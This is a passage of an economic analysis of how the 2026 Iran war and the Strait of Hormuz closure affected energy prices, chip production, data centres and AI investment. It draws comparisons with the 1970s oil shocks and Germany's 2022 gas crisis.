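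A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, and the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in mid-June, but neither fully reopened the strait. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) assumed that it would fully reopen by the end of September. Instead, attacks on ships reached a record in October and stayed near that level in November, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf oil exports edge down in November* (2026).

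Oil exports recovered much further than gas exports. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send over 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that bypass the strait, whereas Qatar ships nearly all its LNG through it. In November, Gulf oil exports were at 83% of their pre-war level. Estimates for Qatar's LNG are much lower:

- Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) counted tankers loading at Ras Laffan in early November.
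- Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Insurance costs rise as Qatar’s LNG exports recover* (2026) put exports at about 40% of the old level.
- Rahman (2026), in *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, reports a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November, which is about 53% of the monthly average that QatarEnergy's damage figures imply.

The estimates differ partly because most of these tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack.

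Other producers made up for much of the lost LNG. Between March and October, Qatar and the Emirates shipped over 60 billion cubic metres less than a year earlier, while the rest of the world produced over 40 billion more, so world production fell by only about 6%, according to IEA figures in EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026).

Even that raised gas prices steeply, because households and power plants can't quickly use much less gas. The European benchmark rose from an average of $11.27 per million British thermal units in February to $28.51 in October, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The East Asian benchmark rose from $10.82 to $28.59. *TTF forensics* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the European price peaked on 30 October at €103.94 per megawatt-hour, its highest since December 2022. It had been €32 the day before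 the war, according to The Shipping Tribune's *Qatar’s LNG Recovery Falls Short as Winter Gas Demand Rises*.

The shock isn't over. European gas storage was 69% full in late November, when the price was still €96, according to The News International's *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%* (2026). Earlier that month, stores were at their lowest level for the time of year since records began in 2011. The IEA warns in *Low storage buffers in Europe could prolong global gas market tightness* (2026) that supply could remain tight well into 2027.

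### Why American gas stayed cheap

American natural gas reaches overseas buyers through terminals that chill it for shipping. When the terminals are full, they can't export more gas no matter how much foreign buyers offer, so foreign demand can't push up the American price. The terminals were nearly full when the war began. In March they exported 17.9 billion cubic feet a day, 94% of the maximum the US government had approved, up from 91% in February.

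As a result, natural gas cost far more abroad than in the United States, and whoever had LNG to sell profited from the difference. By late October, an American cargo sold in Europe made a profit of about $100 million, according to Kennedy.

US oil buyers have no such protection, because they pay close to the world price. But data centres use little oil, mostly as diesel for backup generators.

American gas prices remained insulated for the rest of the year. In January, before the war, the EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) forecast an average American gas price of just under $3.50 in 2026 and just under $4.60 in 2027. By November, the EIA expected $3.37 for 2026 and $2.88 for 2027. It expected American gas production to grow by 5.4 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, more than twice the growth in LNG exports. A warm start to the winter also lowered the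 forecast.

AI companies would have paid far more without this insulation. For a data centre powered by small gas turbines, each extra dollar on the gas price adds about 1.2 cents per kWh. At the October price in Europe, its electricity would have cost about 30 cents more per kWh. For Epoch AI's example of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, that would add $2.1 billion a year, or a quarter of what the site costs to own and run. If every AI company had faced this increase and kept its budget fixed, growth in computing would have fallen nearly three months behind. The actual effect would have been smaller, because most American data centres still use the grid, where gas is only one source of power.

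American gas prices may be less insulated from the next crisis. Projects under construction at the start of 2025 are due to add more than 330 billion cubic metres of annual LNG capacity worldwide by 2030, with the largest additions in 2028. If that creates a glut, some American terminals may run below capacity. In a new shock abroad, they could use their spare capacity to export more gas, which would raise American prices when many more data centres rely on gas turbines.

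### What Epoch AI expected in April

Epoch AI published its assessment on 10 April, two days after the ceasefire began. It asked what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and concluded that the war would probably not be "a huge deal" for AI unless it escalated dramatically. The author, an economist of AI rather than an energy expert, called the judgements tentative. They were:

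| Part of the AI supply chain | What could disrupt it | Risk | Importance to AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and Asia outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

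The following months were a good but imperfect test of Epoch AI's forecasts. The physical shortage was milder than in the scenario because some tankers got through, but gas prices rose much further than the 70% increase Epoch AI had seen by April. Its forecast for the United States was right, but the others need closer examination.

### Electricity for chip factories

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. Two of the three main memory manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are in South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea both import their gas as LNG and get roughly 30–40% of their electricity from it.

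TSMC used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. Epoch AI estimates that this cost about $3 billion, or less than 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC and SK Hynix both had operating margins above 50%, so Epoch AI concluded that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production.

The Asian gas price rose by 164% between February and October. If TSMC's electricity price had risen as much, its annual electricity bill would have grown by about $5 billion, reducing its operating margin by roughly five percentage points. The true increase was almost certainly smaller, since most of Taiwan's electricity comes from sources other than gas.

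The effect on the price of an AI chip would be smaller still. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000. If 3% of that $10,000 goes to electricity, the electricity costs $300, and a 164% increase adds about $490, just over 1% of the selling price. Nvidia could absorb this or pass it on without losing many customers.

A gas shortage would have hurt the factories whatever the price. South Korea was among the buyers that lost Qatari gas under long-term contracts, according to QatarEnergy's statement in The Peninsula. But between March and October, Asian importers bought twice as much LNG from Atlantic producers, mainly the United States, as they had a year earlier. Some power companies also switched from gas to coal.

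The cuts fell largely on users who could not afford the higher prices. In Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, fertiliser plants produced less because they couldn't get enough LNG, according to the IEA. Asia's total gas demand fell by only about 0.5% in the first half of the year. This fits Epoch AI's argument that chipmakers would be among the last to go without, though it doesn't show how close Taiwan or South Korea came to rationing.

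The growth of AI computing capacity is the best broad check on chip output. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would be hard to explain if the war had stopped TSMC's most advanced factories for long. The estimate doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because chips take months to make and install. Many chips that started running in 2026 left the factory before the war, and a production problem in the autumn might not affect capacity until 2027.

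### Helium

Chip factories use helium as an inert gas and to cool wafers, the silicon discs they make chips on. The Persian Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar, so the closure removed a larger share of the world's helium supply than of its liquefied natural gas supply.

There was still enough helium for chipmakers if they could outbid other users. Epoch AI cites an estimate that semiconductors use 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappeared and chipmakers kept all of theirs, other users, including hospitals with MRI scanners and makers of optical fibre, would have 43% less. AI chips use only part of the semiconductor industry's helium, so makers of AI chips could have kept their supply even if makers of cheaper chips had lost some.

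In April, South Korea said its helium reserves would last through June, and its memory makers were trying to buy more from the United States, which produces about a third of the world's supply. June has long passed and AI computing has continued to grow, which suggests that no severe helium shortage reached AI chip production. Qatar extracts helium from the same natural gas that it exports as LNG, so its helium output has probably partly recovered too. But a partial shortage could have raised costs or held back some memory production without showing up in estimates of total computing.

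### Data centres in Europe and Asia

Epoch AI thought that planned data centres in Europe and Asia would be at risk if their total costs rose by 10–20%. In April, gas prices had not risen nearly enough to increase costs by that much.

By October, gas prices had risen enough to make the risk more serious. If electricity prices had risen as much, the cost of a data centre that normally spends 7% of its budget on power would have risen by about 11%. In Britain, where the share is about 18%, the increase would have been about 28%. These are upper limits, because wind, solar and nuclear plants don't burn gas. Electricity prices can follow gas prices closely when a gas plant is the most expensive one needed to meet demand, but in many hours it isn't.

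Developers also have to consider prices over a data centre's whole life, and one that opens in 2028 won't pay October 2026 prices. The IEA estimates that the war will remove 140 billion cubic metres of LNG supply between 2026 and 2030, equivalent to 15% of the new supply due over that period. Most of the loss comes in the first two years, so gas may be much cheaper by the time a new site opens.

OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK in April fits Epoch AI's prediction. But British electricity was expensive long before the war, so the war probably wasn't the main cause.

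Even a cancelled project may not reduce the world's supply of AI computing. Its chips can go to the United States if a site there has power, though grid connections are scarce there too. Nvidia could also lower its prices to prevent the cancellation, which its gross margin of 70–75% meant it could afford. But while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to another buyer at full price.

### Data centres and money in the Gulf

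Iranian drones and missiles also hit data centres in the Gulf belonging to the cloud companies Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and some of Amazon's services failed. Neither company used the damaged sites for AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI. Its planned capacity is more than 1 GW at first and eventually 5 GW.

Losing the first gigawatt would matter more to OpenAI than to the industry. That gigawatt is less than 2% of the power that the world's AI chips probably need at the end of 2026, or about a week's growth. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than 10% of the world's AI data centres, partly because its economies make up only about 2% of world GDP. If that 10% disappeared and nobody built it elsewhere, AI computing would fall about 40 days behind.

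The attacks in October and November suggest that the danger to Gulf projects has lasted much longer than investors could have hoped in April. Shipping insurance gives some idea of the increased risk. At the start of the year, war-risk cover for a ship entering the Gulf cost about 0.25% of the ship's value. It now costs up to 5%, and sometimes more, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Data centres face different dangers from tankers, but developers must similarly weigh the risk of attack before putting billions of dollars' worth of chips within range of Iranian missiles.

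Epoch AI thought that losing Gulf investment might do more harm than losing Gulf data centres. The sovereign wealth funds of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar together hold over $5 trillion, and Gulf investments in AI reportedly totalled as much as $300 billion. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that "$100B or more" was available in the Middle East. But the Gulf was supplying AI with only tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's total capital spending was heading towards $1 trillion a year.

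By November the threat to this money had probably eased for the oil exporters. Oil averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, and in August the EIA forecast an average of $87 for 2026. Exporting 83% as much oil at a price 26% higher brings in about 5% more revenue. This rough estimate leaves out the spring, when exports were far lower, as well as higher insurance costs, war damage and Gulf governments' spending on defence. Qatar is worse off, because the attacks on Ras Laffan are estimated to have cut its revenue by $20 billion a year.

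In March, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia both said they did not plan to change their investment strategies. This is weak evidence of their plans, because governments have good reason to say it whatever they intend. An oil shock can also affect AI funding through share prices and interest rates, which may matter more than the Gulf funds' decisions.

### Shortages that the war didn't cause

The war did not cause all of the many shortages that AI companies faced in 2026, since several began earlier. The rush for gas turbines and PJM's first capacity shortfall both date from 2025. Wholesale electricity on PJM's grid was much more expensive in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, but two of those three months came before the war, and American gas then became cheaper.

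The quantity sold also helps to show why a price rose. It falls when a war damages supply, as happened with LNG, and grows when demand is strong, as has happened with AI chips and the computing they provide.

High-bandwidth memory is scarce mainly because AI companies want more than the factories can make. The war could have made the shortage worse, since South Korea lost both gas and helium, but any effect was small compared with the growth in demand. A developer in the United States waiting for chips or a grid connection in late 2026 would probably have been waiting even without the war.

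### What would a worse shock look like?

The closure would have harmed AI much more if Taiwan had been unable to get enough LNG at any price. Taiwan avoided this in 2026 because Asian buyers could replace much of their Gulf supply with cargoes from elsewhere. In September, Gas Outlook (2026) described the market as "tight, but non-catastrophic". Taiwan's government also said that an unnamed "major" gas-producing country had assured it of supply.

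A worse shock than the Hormuz closure would have to remove several suppliers at once or stop ships from reaching Taiwan. The United States now exports far more LNG than the closure removed, so a long outage at American export terminals during a Gulf war would be extremely serious for Asia. The outage would also leave more gas in the United States, so American data centres could have cheap power while the factories that supply their chips ran short of power. A blockade of Taiwan would be worse, because it would stop LNG from every country and probably much of the trade in chips and materials.

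Storage would buy little time. Asia can store less gas than Europe, which enters winter with months of supply. Suppose Taiwan had two weeks of normal LNG use in its tanks. How long that lasted would depend on how much LNG still arrived:

time until stocks run out = days of normal use in store ÷ share of imports lost

After that, the government would have to decide whose electricity to cut. Taiwan already keeps electricity cheaper for households than for industry, so it might protect homes first. But Epoch AI suspects that chip factories would have priority over other businesses, and that the US government would help supply Taiwan if chip production were at risk.

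The table shows how large a cut everyone else would face if TSMC kept all its electricity, assuming that gas provides 30–40% of Taiwan's power, TSMC still uses 8%, and other power plants can't produce more.

| Share of LNG imports lost | Time until two weeks' stock runs out | Cut for all other users after that |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 weeks | 7–9% |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 16–22% |
| 100% | 2 weeks | 33–43% |

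Taiwan could probably keep TSMC running for a long time in the first case, especially if coal plants could make up some of the loss. In the last case, the rest of the island would still have more than half its normal electricity, so TSMC could in principle continue, but few governments could impose such a cut on households and hospitals for months. Even if TSMC had first claim on the power, an unstable grid could interrupt chip production, and the local suppliers it depends on might not have the same priority.

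If TSMC's advanced factories stopped for a month and then resumed production where they left off, AI computing power would eventually be about a month behind, or 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Restarting the factories and replacing spoiled wafers would add to the delay. The full effect would take time to reach AI companies, because the chips in their data centres would keep running and those already made would keep arriving. A three-month stop would leave computing power 21% lower, the same as if every new data centre in the world opened three months late.

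## What do the oil shocks of the 1970s tell us?

Chips kept improving quickly through both oil shocks of the 1970s, though chipmakers lost sales in the recessions that followed. The wider economy suffered far more than oil's share of costs would suggest. Economists still disagree about how much of the damage came from expensive oil and how much from central banks raising interest rates in response. If AI companies can still get power, a recession is probably a bigger threat to them than expensive energy. The 1970s are a poorer guide to a physical shortage of electricity, because computing used so little of it then.

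### What happened to oil

Syria and Egypt attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Eleven days later, the Arab members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) announced an embargo on countries they saw as Israel's supporters, and then cut their total production. *Historical Oil Shocks* (Hamilton, 2010) puts the cut at 4.4 million barrels a day by November.

The second shock began with the Iranian revolution, when strikes spread to the oil fields. Other producers replaced only about a third of the lost Iranian oil. In September 1980 Iraq attacked Iran, and the war cut world production by about 6% for a few months. The table combines Hamilton's supply figures with prices from The Geography of Transport Systems.

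| | 1973–74 | 1979–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest initial cut, barrels a day | 4.4 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of world production | 7.5% | 7% |
| Price per barrel before | $4.31 | $15.85 |
| Price per barrel after | $10.11 | $39.50 |
| Price rise | 135% | 149% |
| Start of US recession | November 1973 | January 1980 |

Relative to the size of its market, the gas shock of 2026 was about as large as the oil shock of 1973. World LNG production fell by about 6%, and the European gas price rose by about 150%. But LNG supplies a much smaller share of the world's energy than oil did in 1973.

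Alongside war, the global business cycle played a central role in the oil price rises of the 1970s, according to the magazine Resources. In the two years before the embargo, American producer prices rose by 42% for lumber and 96% for food and animal feed, but by only 10% for crude oil, so oil would probably have become more expensive even without the embargo. Hamilton accepts this but argues that political events determined when producers cut supply and by how much. The cause matters because a boom that drives up oil prices may end in a recession for reasons other than oil.

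American price controls made the oil shocks worse by stopping filling stations from charging enough to balance supply and demand, so drivers queued. Hamilton cites an estimate that by March 1974 the time spent waiting added 50% to the cost of petrol for city drivers. Data centres wait for grid connections for a similar reason. Utilities don't sell places in the queue to the highest bidder, so scarce power affects developers largely through delay.

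### Why output fell so much

Losing a little energy should, in theory, cost an economy little. A factory will outbid other users for a barrel of oil as long as the barrel costs less than the output it would lose without it. For small losses, this gives a rule of thumb:

fall in output ≈ cost share of energy × fall in energy use

Hamilton's figures show that the rule fits the 1970s badly. In the six months after September 1973, world oil production averaged 2.3 million barrels a day lower. At $12 a barrel, the missing oil was worth $5.1 billion. Yet American output alone fell by 2.5% between early 1974 and early 1975, or about $38 billion a year. Even if the shortage had lasted a full year, the missing oil would have been worth about a quarter of the lost American output.

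Hamilton's explanation is that people changed what they bought. Drivers put off buying cars, especially large American ones, and the workers and machines that made them couldn't quickly switch to other products. The workers' lost income then reduced spending elsewhere. In the year from spring 1979, the American economy shrank by 0.4%, but falling car output took 0.8 percentage points off growth, so the rest of the economy grew. In the earlier recession, falling car output accounted for only 0.5 points of the 2.5% fall.

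### Oil or interest rates?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates around the same time as each oil shock, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the recessions. Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997), in *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, tried to separate the two with a statistical model of seven monthly series, including output, prices, oil and interest rates, from 1965 to 1995. They simulated a rise in the oil price twice, first with the Federal Reserve responding as it usually had, and then with its interest rate held where it would have been without the shock. The Federal Reserve's response accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the lost output.

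In their model, oil explains little of the 1974–75 recession. Prices of other commodities had also risen sharply, and the Federal Reserve responded to those as well. The model shows no recession when interest rates are held steady. Oil matters more in the later episode, where the 1979 price rise and the Federal Reserve's response to it explain the fall in output through 1981. After that, the main cause was a separate tightening of monetary policy under Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, who was trying to end inflation.

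Hamilton and Herrera (2000), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, doubted that the Federal Reserve could have kept interest rates so low. In a typical simulation, it would have had to set them below what the public expected for 36 months in a row. Hamilton and Herrera also objected that the model explained output using only the previous seven months of data, whereas other studies had found that oil does the most damage after three or four quarters. When they used twelve months, the effect of oil roughly doubled, and holding interest rates steady no longer prevented a downturn.

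Bernanke and colleagues replied with a model that uses four quarters of past data and holds interest rates steady for only a year. According to Levi's *Can Monetary Policy Mitigate The Effects of Oil Shocks*, monetary policy still explains about half of the lost output in that model.

More recent evidence comes from periods when interest rates were stuck near zero and central banks didn't raise them after an oil shock. *How Oil Shocks Propagate* (Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev, 2026) compares these periods with normal ones in Japan, Britain and the United States, using movements in oil futures around OPEC announcements to identify unexpected news about supply. In normal times, a shock that raised the oil price by 10% lowered Japanese industrial production by over 1% after a year. When interest rates were near zero, production rose by about 1%. American production fell by up to 0.9% in normal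 times and rose by nearly 0.8% when rates were near zero.

These results suggest that monetary policy matters a great deal, but they aren't conclusive. The difference in Japan isn't statistically significant with another well-known measure of oil supply shocks, and Miyamoto and colleagues found no such difference in Canada or the euro area. A reasonable guess is that monetary policy caused half of the damage, but the true share could be well above or below that.

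Which AI companies are exposed depends on whether the damage comes from energy prices or interest rates. Higher interest rates make a data centre more expensive to finance even if its electricity stays cheap, so an energy shock could hurt American developers without affecting the American gas market.

### Did expensive energy redirect invention?

High energy prices led inventors to work more on saving energy. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on energy patenting. Popp measured that quality by using patent citations to estimate how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors. He estimated that a 10% rise in energy prices increases energy technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5% in the long run, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. At that rate,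 doubling energy prices would eventually raise the share by a little over a quarter.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, looked for the same effect across the whole American economy. Their model has two kinds of technical progress, one that saves fossil energy and one that makes better use of workers and capital. They calculate the level of energy-saving technology as:

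energy-saving technology = (output ÷ fossil energy used) × (energy's share of income)^(ε ÷ (ε − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily firms can replace energy with other inputs in the short run. Hassler and colleagues put it at 0.02. If the price of energy doubled relative to that of other inputs, firms would at first use only about 1.4% less energy per unit of other inputs.

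By this measure, energy-saving technology hardly improved between 1949 and 1973, then began to improve quickly. Fossil energy use per worker grew along with output until the early 1970s and has fallen since. Hassler and colleagues conclude that energy scarcity redirected research toward saving energy.

The timing fits, but the measure probably exaggerates the role of invention. With ε so low, changes in energy's share of income hardly affect the result, so the formula mostly measures output per unit of fossil energy. That ratio also rises when an economy moves from steelmaking to services, or when a nuclear plant replaces one that burns oil. Popp's patent data are more direct evidence of invention, though they don't show how much energy an invention saved.

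The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so energy-saving research takes people away from other work. With the published settings, moving a tenth of researchers to energy-saving work raises energy-saving progress from zero to about 2.3% a year and slows other technical progress from 1.6% to about 1.45% a year. The trade-off may be smaller in AI, where a method that needs fewer calculations saves both chips and electricity.

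The 1970s also show that this kind of adaptation takes years. People bought smaller cars and industry installed more efficient equipment, but too late to prevent either recession. World oil consumption fell significantly in the early 1980s. Saudi Arabia shut down three quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 but could not hold up the price, which fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to $12 in 1986.

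AI hardware already becomes about 40% more energy efficient each year, much faster than energy efficiency improves in the model. A higher electricity price would add little incentive to save energy, since electricity is only about 7% of the cost of computing. A shortage would add much more, because the computing done with each kilowatt-hour is worth many times what the electricity costs. A company that can't get more power has good reason to pay for more efficient chips.

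### How utilities misjudged demand

American electricity sales grew by more than 7% a year in the decade before 1973, enough to double every ten years. In the following decade they grew by a little over 2% a year, as electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. In 1974 utilities still expected peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year over the next decade. They lowered their forecasts repeatedly, but did not get them down to about 3% until the early 1980s.

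Small differences in the growth rate had large consequences because power stations took so long to build. A utility that expected demand to grow 7% a year would have planned to double its capacity in ten years. Demand actually grew by about a quarter, so the utility would have ended up with over 50% more capacity than it needed. Utilities then raised their prices to pay for the new plants, which reduced demand further.

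Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. They did so partly because demand was slow, but also because construction costs and interest rates rose and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter safety rules.

State regulators largely decided who paid for the abandoned plants. They often let utilities recover the money from customers over several years but not earn a profit on it, so shareholders bore some of the loss. Taxpayers bore some too, because utilities could deduct their losses. In Washington State, lenders bore the loss when the Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted in 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors. It was the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time.

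These mistakes left many regions with plenty of generating capacity in the 1980s. If utilities overestimate demand from data centres today, AI companies may likewise find power easier to get, while households help pay for plants they don't need. Regulators can help protect other customers by making developers commit money before a utility builds anything, but this may delay power for data centres that turn out to need it.

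### What happened to computers

Neither oil shock obviously slowed progress in chips. Intel's 4004 processor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, its 8086 had 29,000 in 1978, and its 80286 had 134,000 in 1982. The number doubled about every 22 months between 1971 and 1978, and about every 20 months between 1978 and 1982. Memory chips improved at least as fast, with the capacity of the leading type roughly quadrupling every three years through the decade.

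Progress had been faster in the 1960s, when the number of components on the most advanced chips doubled about every year. In 1975 Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, predicted the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. He expected this because chip designers had nearly run out of ways to pack components closer together without making them smaller, which was a problem of engineering rather than energy.

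Sales were much less steady. Intel doubled its revenue to $135 million in 1974, hardly grew in 1975, and grew by 65% in 1976. Its revenue fell by about 8% in 1981, the year a second recession began. IBM, by far the largest computer maker, did better in the mid-1970s. Its revenue grew by roughly 4% after inflation in both 1974 and 1975, partly because it rented out many of its machines and kept collecting the rent when new orders fell.

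The chip slump of 1985 helps separate the effects of recession from those of energy prices. Intel's revenue fell by 16% that year, twice as much as in 1981, even though oil was getting cheaper and the American economy was growing. Chipmakers had built more factories than demand justified. Weak demand can evidently hurt the industry badly without a rise in energy prices. The slumps of 1975 and 1981 look much the same, so expensive electricity probably contributed little to them directly.

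Energy prices even created some demand for chips. Carmakers began using microprocessors to control engines, partly to meet new American rules on fuel economy and emissions. By 1981, General Motors was fitting them to nearly all its American cars.

This record is mildly reassuring for AI, since it suggests that chip technology can keep advancing through two recessions and a large rise in energy prices, as long as companies keep paying for research. But computer companies in the 1970s never had to find several gigawatts for one building, so their experience can't show what happens when new computers can't run for lack of power.

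### The European gas crisis of 2022

Germany was a later test of how an industrial economy copes with losing fuel. It had bought more than half of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists estimated that ending all energy imports from Russia would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. But Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, thought that suddenly losing Russian gas could cost up to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the German economy.

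Russia reduced its gas deliveries over the summer of 2022 and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Yet German GDP grew by more than 1% in 2022 and fell by less than 1% in 2023. Industry used about 15% less gas in 2022 than its average over the previous four years. By the end of the year, production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper had fallen by about a fifth, but industrial production as a whole had fallen only slightly.

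The optimistic economists were much closer to the truth, though they had modelled a sudden embargo and Germany had an easier time. The gas stopped in stages, which gave the country a summer to fill its stores, and the winter was mild. The government spent heavily to protect households and businesses from high prices, and helped open the first LNG import terminal within ten months of the invasion.

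The plants that closed mostly made basic materials that Germany could import. BASF shut one of its two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen, along with several other chemical units. The aluminium company Speira stopped smelting at its plant near Düsseldorf and concentrated on recycling and processing metal. Energy makes up a large part of the cost of ammonia and aluminium, and both can be shipped from places where energy is cheaper. Manufacturers that used these materials could therefore keep working.

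Customers can also import computing, since most of them don't need a data centre in their own country. But energy is a much smaller part of the cost of computing than of ammonia, so a European data centre would be less likely to close than an ammonia plant facing the same energy price. Germany could buy ammonia from many countries, but no other company could quickly replace TSMC's output of advanced chips if Taiwan ran out of gas.

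Germany also adapted faster than one might expect from the near-zero elasticity in Hassler and colleagues' model. The comparison is loose, because the model treats all fossil fuels as one input, while German companies could replace some of their gas with oil or coal. AI data centres on the grid benefit when power companies switch fuels, but a site that runs on its own gas turbines can switch only if they can burn another fuel and it has a supply of that fuel.

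### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil generated about 17% of American electricity in 1973 and generates less than 1% now. A shock like the 1970s embargo would therefore reach American data centres mainly through inflation, interest rates and spending, and only slightly through their power bills. Gas has become far more important to electricity generation, but its price still varies much more between continents than oil's does.

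An electricity shortage could reduce AI output by much more than electricity's low share of AI costs suggests. Oil was also a small part of the American economy, at 4.8% of GDP even in 2008, when it was exceptionally expensive. A low share means that AI companies can afford to pay more for power, but it doesn't limit what they lose when they can't get enough. If a data centre lost a tenth of its electricity, the rule of thumb would predict a fall in output of only 0.7%. The real fall could approach 10%, because chips can't run on anything else. Operators could reduce the loss somewhat by running the chips more slowly, which usually makes them more efficient.

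The largest difference between AI and the 1970s oil economy is how fast AI's energy supply has to grow. After 1973, the United States adapted to scarce oil by using less of it, and oil consumption per person has fallen since peaking that decade. Recent growth in AI computing has depended on power roughly doubling every year, in addition to gains from better hardware. To keep computing growing 2.6-fold a year without more power, companies would have to make their hardware 160% more efficient each year, four times the recent improvement of about 40%. The energy savings that eventually ended the oil crisis came far too slowly to sustain that growth.

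## Could an energy shock slow AI by cutting investment or public support?

An energy shock could slow AI far more by reducing investment or public support than by raising the price of electricity. Three of the four companies that spend the most on data centres now invest more than their businesses bring in, so they increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders. Companies also need permission to build data centres, and American voters who are angry about electricity bills have begun to refuse it. But the 2026 energy crisis has not clearly slowed investment. The biggest spenders raised their planned spending in the first months of the war with Iran, and most of the fall in AI shares that autumn seems to have had other causes.

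### From oil prices to interest rates

As in the 1970s, expensive fuel can push up inflation and lead central banks to raise interest rates, so companies pay more to borrow. Higher rates also tend to lower share prices because safe bonds pay better. A weaker economy reduces the advertising and cloud revenue that pays for data centres.

The first steps, higher inflation and higher interest rates, happened in 2026. American inflation reached 4.2% in May, according to Linklaters' *One hundred days in*, though underlying inflation had been above target before the war. The Federal Reserve waited at first, because a brief rise in fuel prices might have ended before higher interest rates had any effect. It raised rates on 16 September, when the war was in its seventh month and diesel cost a record $6.40 a gallon. ABC News' *Why the Federal Reserve is lifting rates now, and what it means* (2026)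 gives strong economic growth as another reason. In November the Bank of England raised its rate for the first time in three years, and said its next moves would depend largely on the war.

Data centres depend more on long-term interest rates than on the short-term rates that central banks set directly. The usual benchmark is the ten-year Treasury yield, the rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years. It reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002, after staying around 4.5% for much of the year.

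Energy explains only part of that rise. Analysts at the bank ING, quoted in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), attribute it mainly to inflation and government deficits, and about a fifth of it to AI. Most of the AI effect came from investors expecting faster productivity growth, and about a quarter came from AI companies' borrowing. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to deficits. If Brooks is right, an end to the war wouldn't make long-term borrowing cheap again.

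### How much AI companies depend on outside money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what they said they would spend over the whole year. The January figures predate the war. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

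| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 180 | 200 | 200 |
| Meta | 125 | 138 | 140 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | at least 645 | 733 | 730 |

The companies' spending plans are the best evidence that the energy crisis did not deter the biggest spenders. Microsoft was the only one to lower its plan between July and October, and it did so because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The companies also expect to spend more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices for memory and other equipment, so the companies may not get more computing than they planned in January.

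The companies have less and less of their own money to cover this spending. In the third quarter, free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital spending) was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Google's parent company Alphabet, and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, but the four companies' combined total was −$26 billion. Epoch AI had predicted that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in that quarter. The rating agency S&P expects the six largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

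Long contracts make it harder for big tech companies to cut back. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started yet. Meta is paying for only a fifth of two data-centre projects expected to cost $41 billion, leaving other investors to provide about $33 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Commitments like these should keep construction going through a short shock, but in a long one they would leave the companies paying for data centres they could no longer easily afford.

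Smaller companies are much more exposed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, ran into trouble in October, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record in November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

### What a higher interest rate costs a data centre

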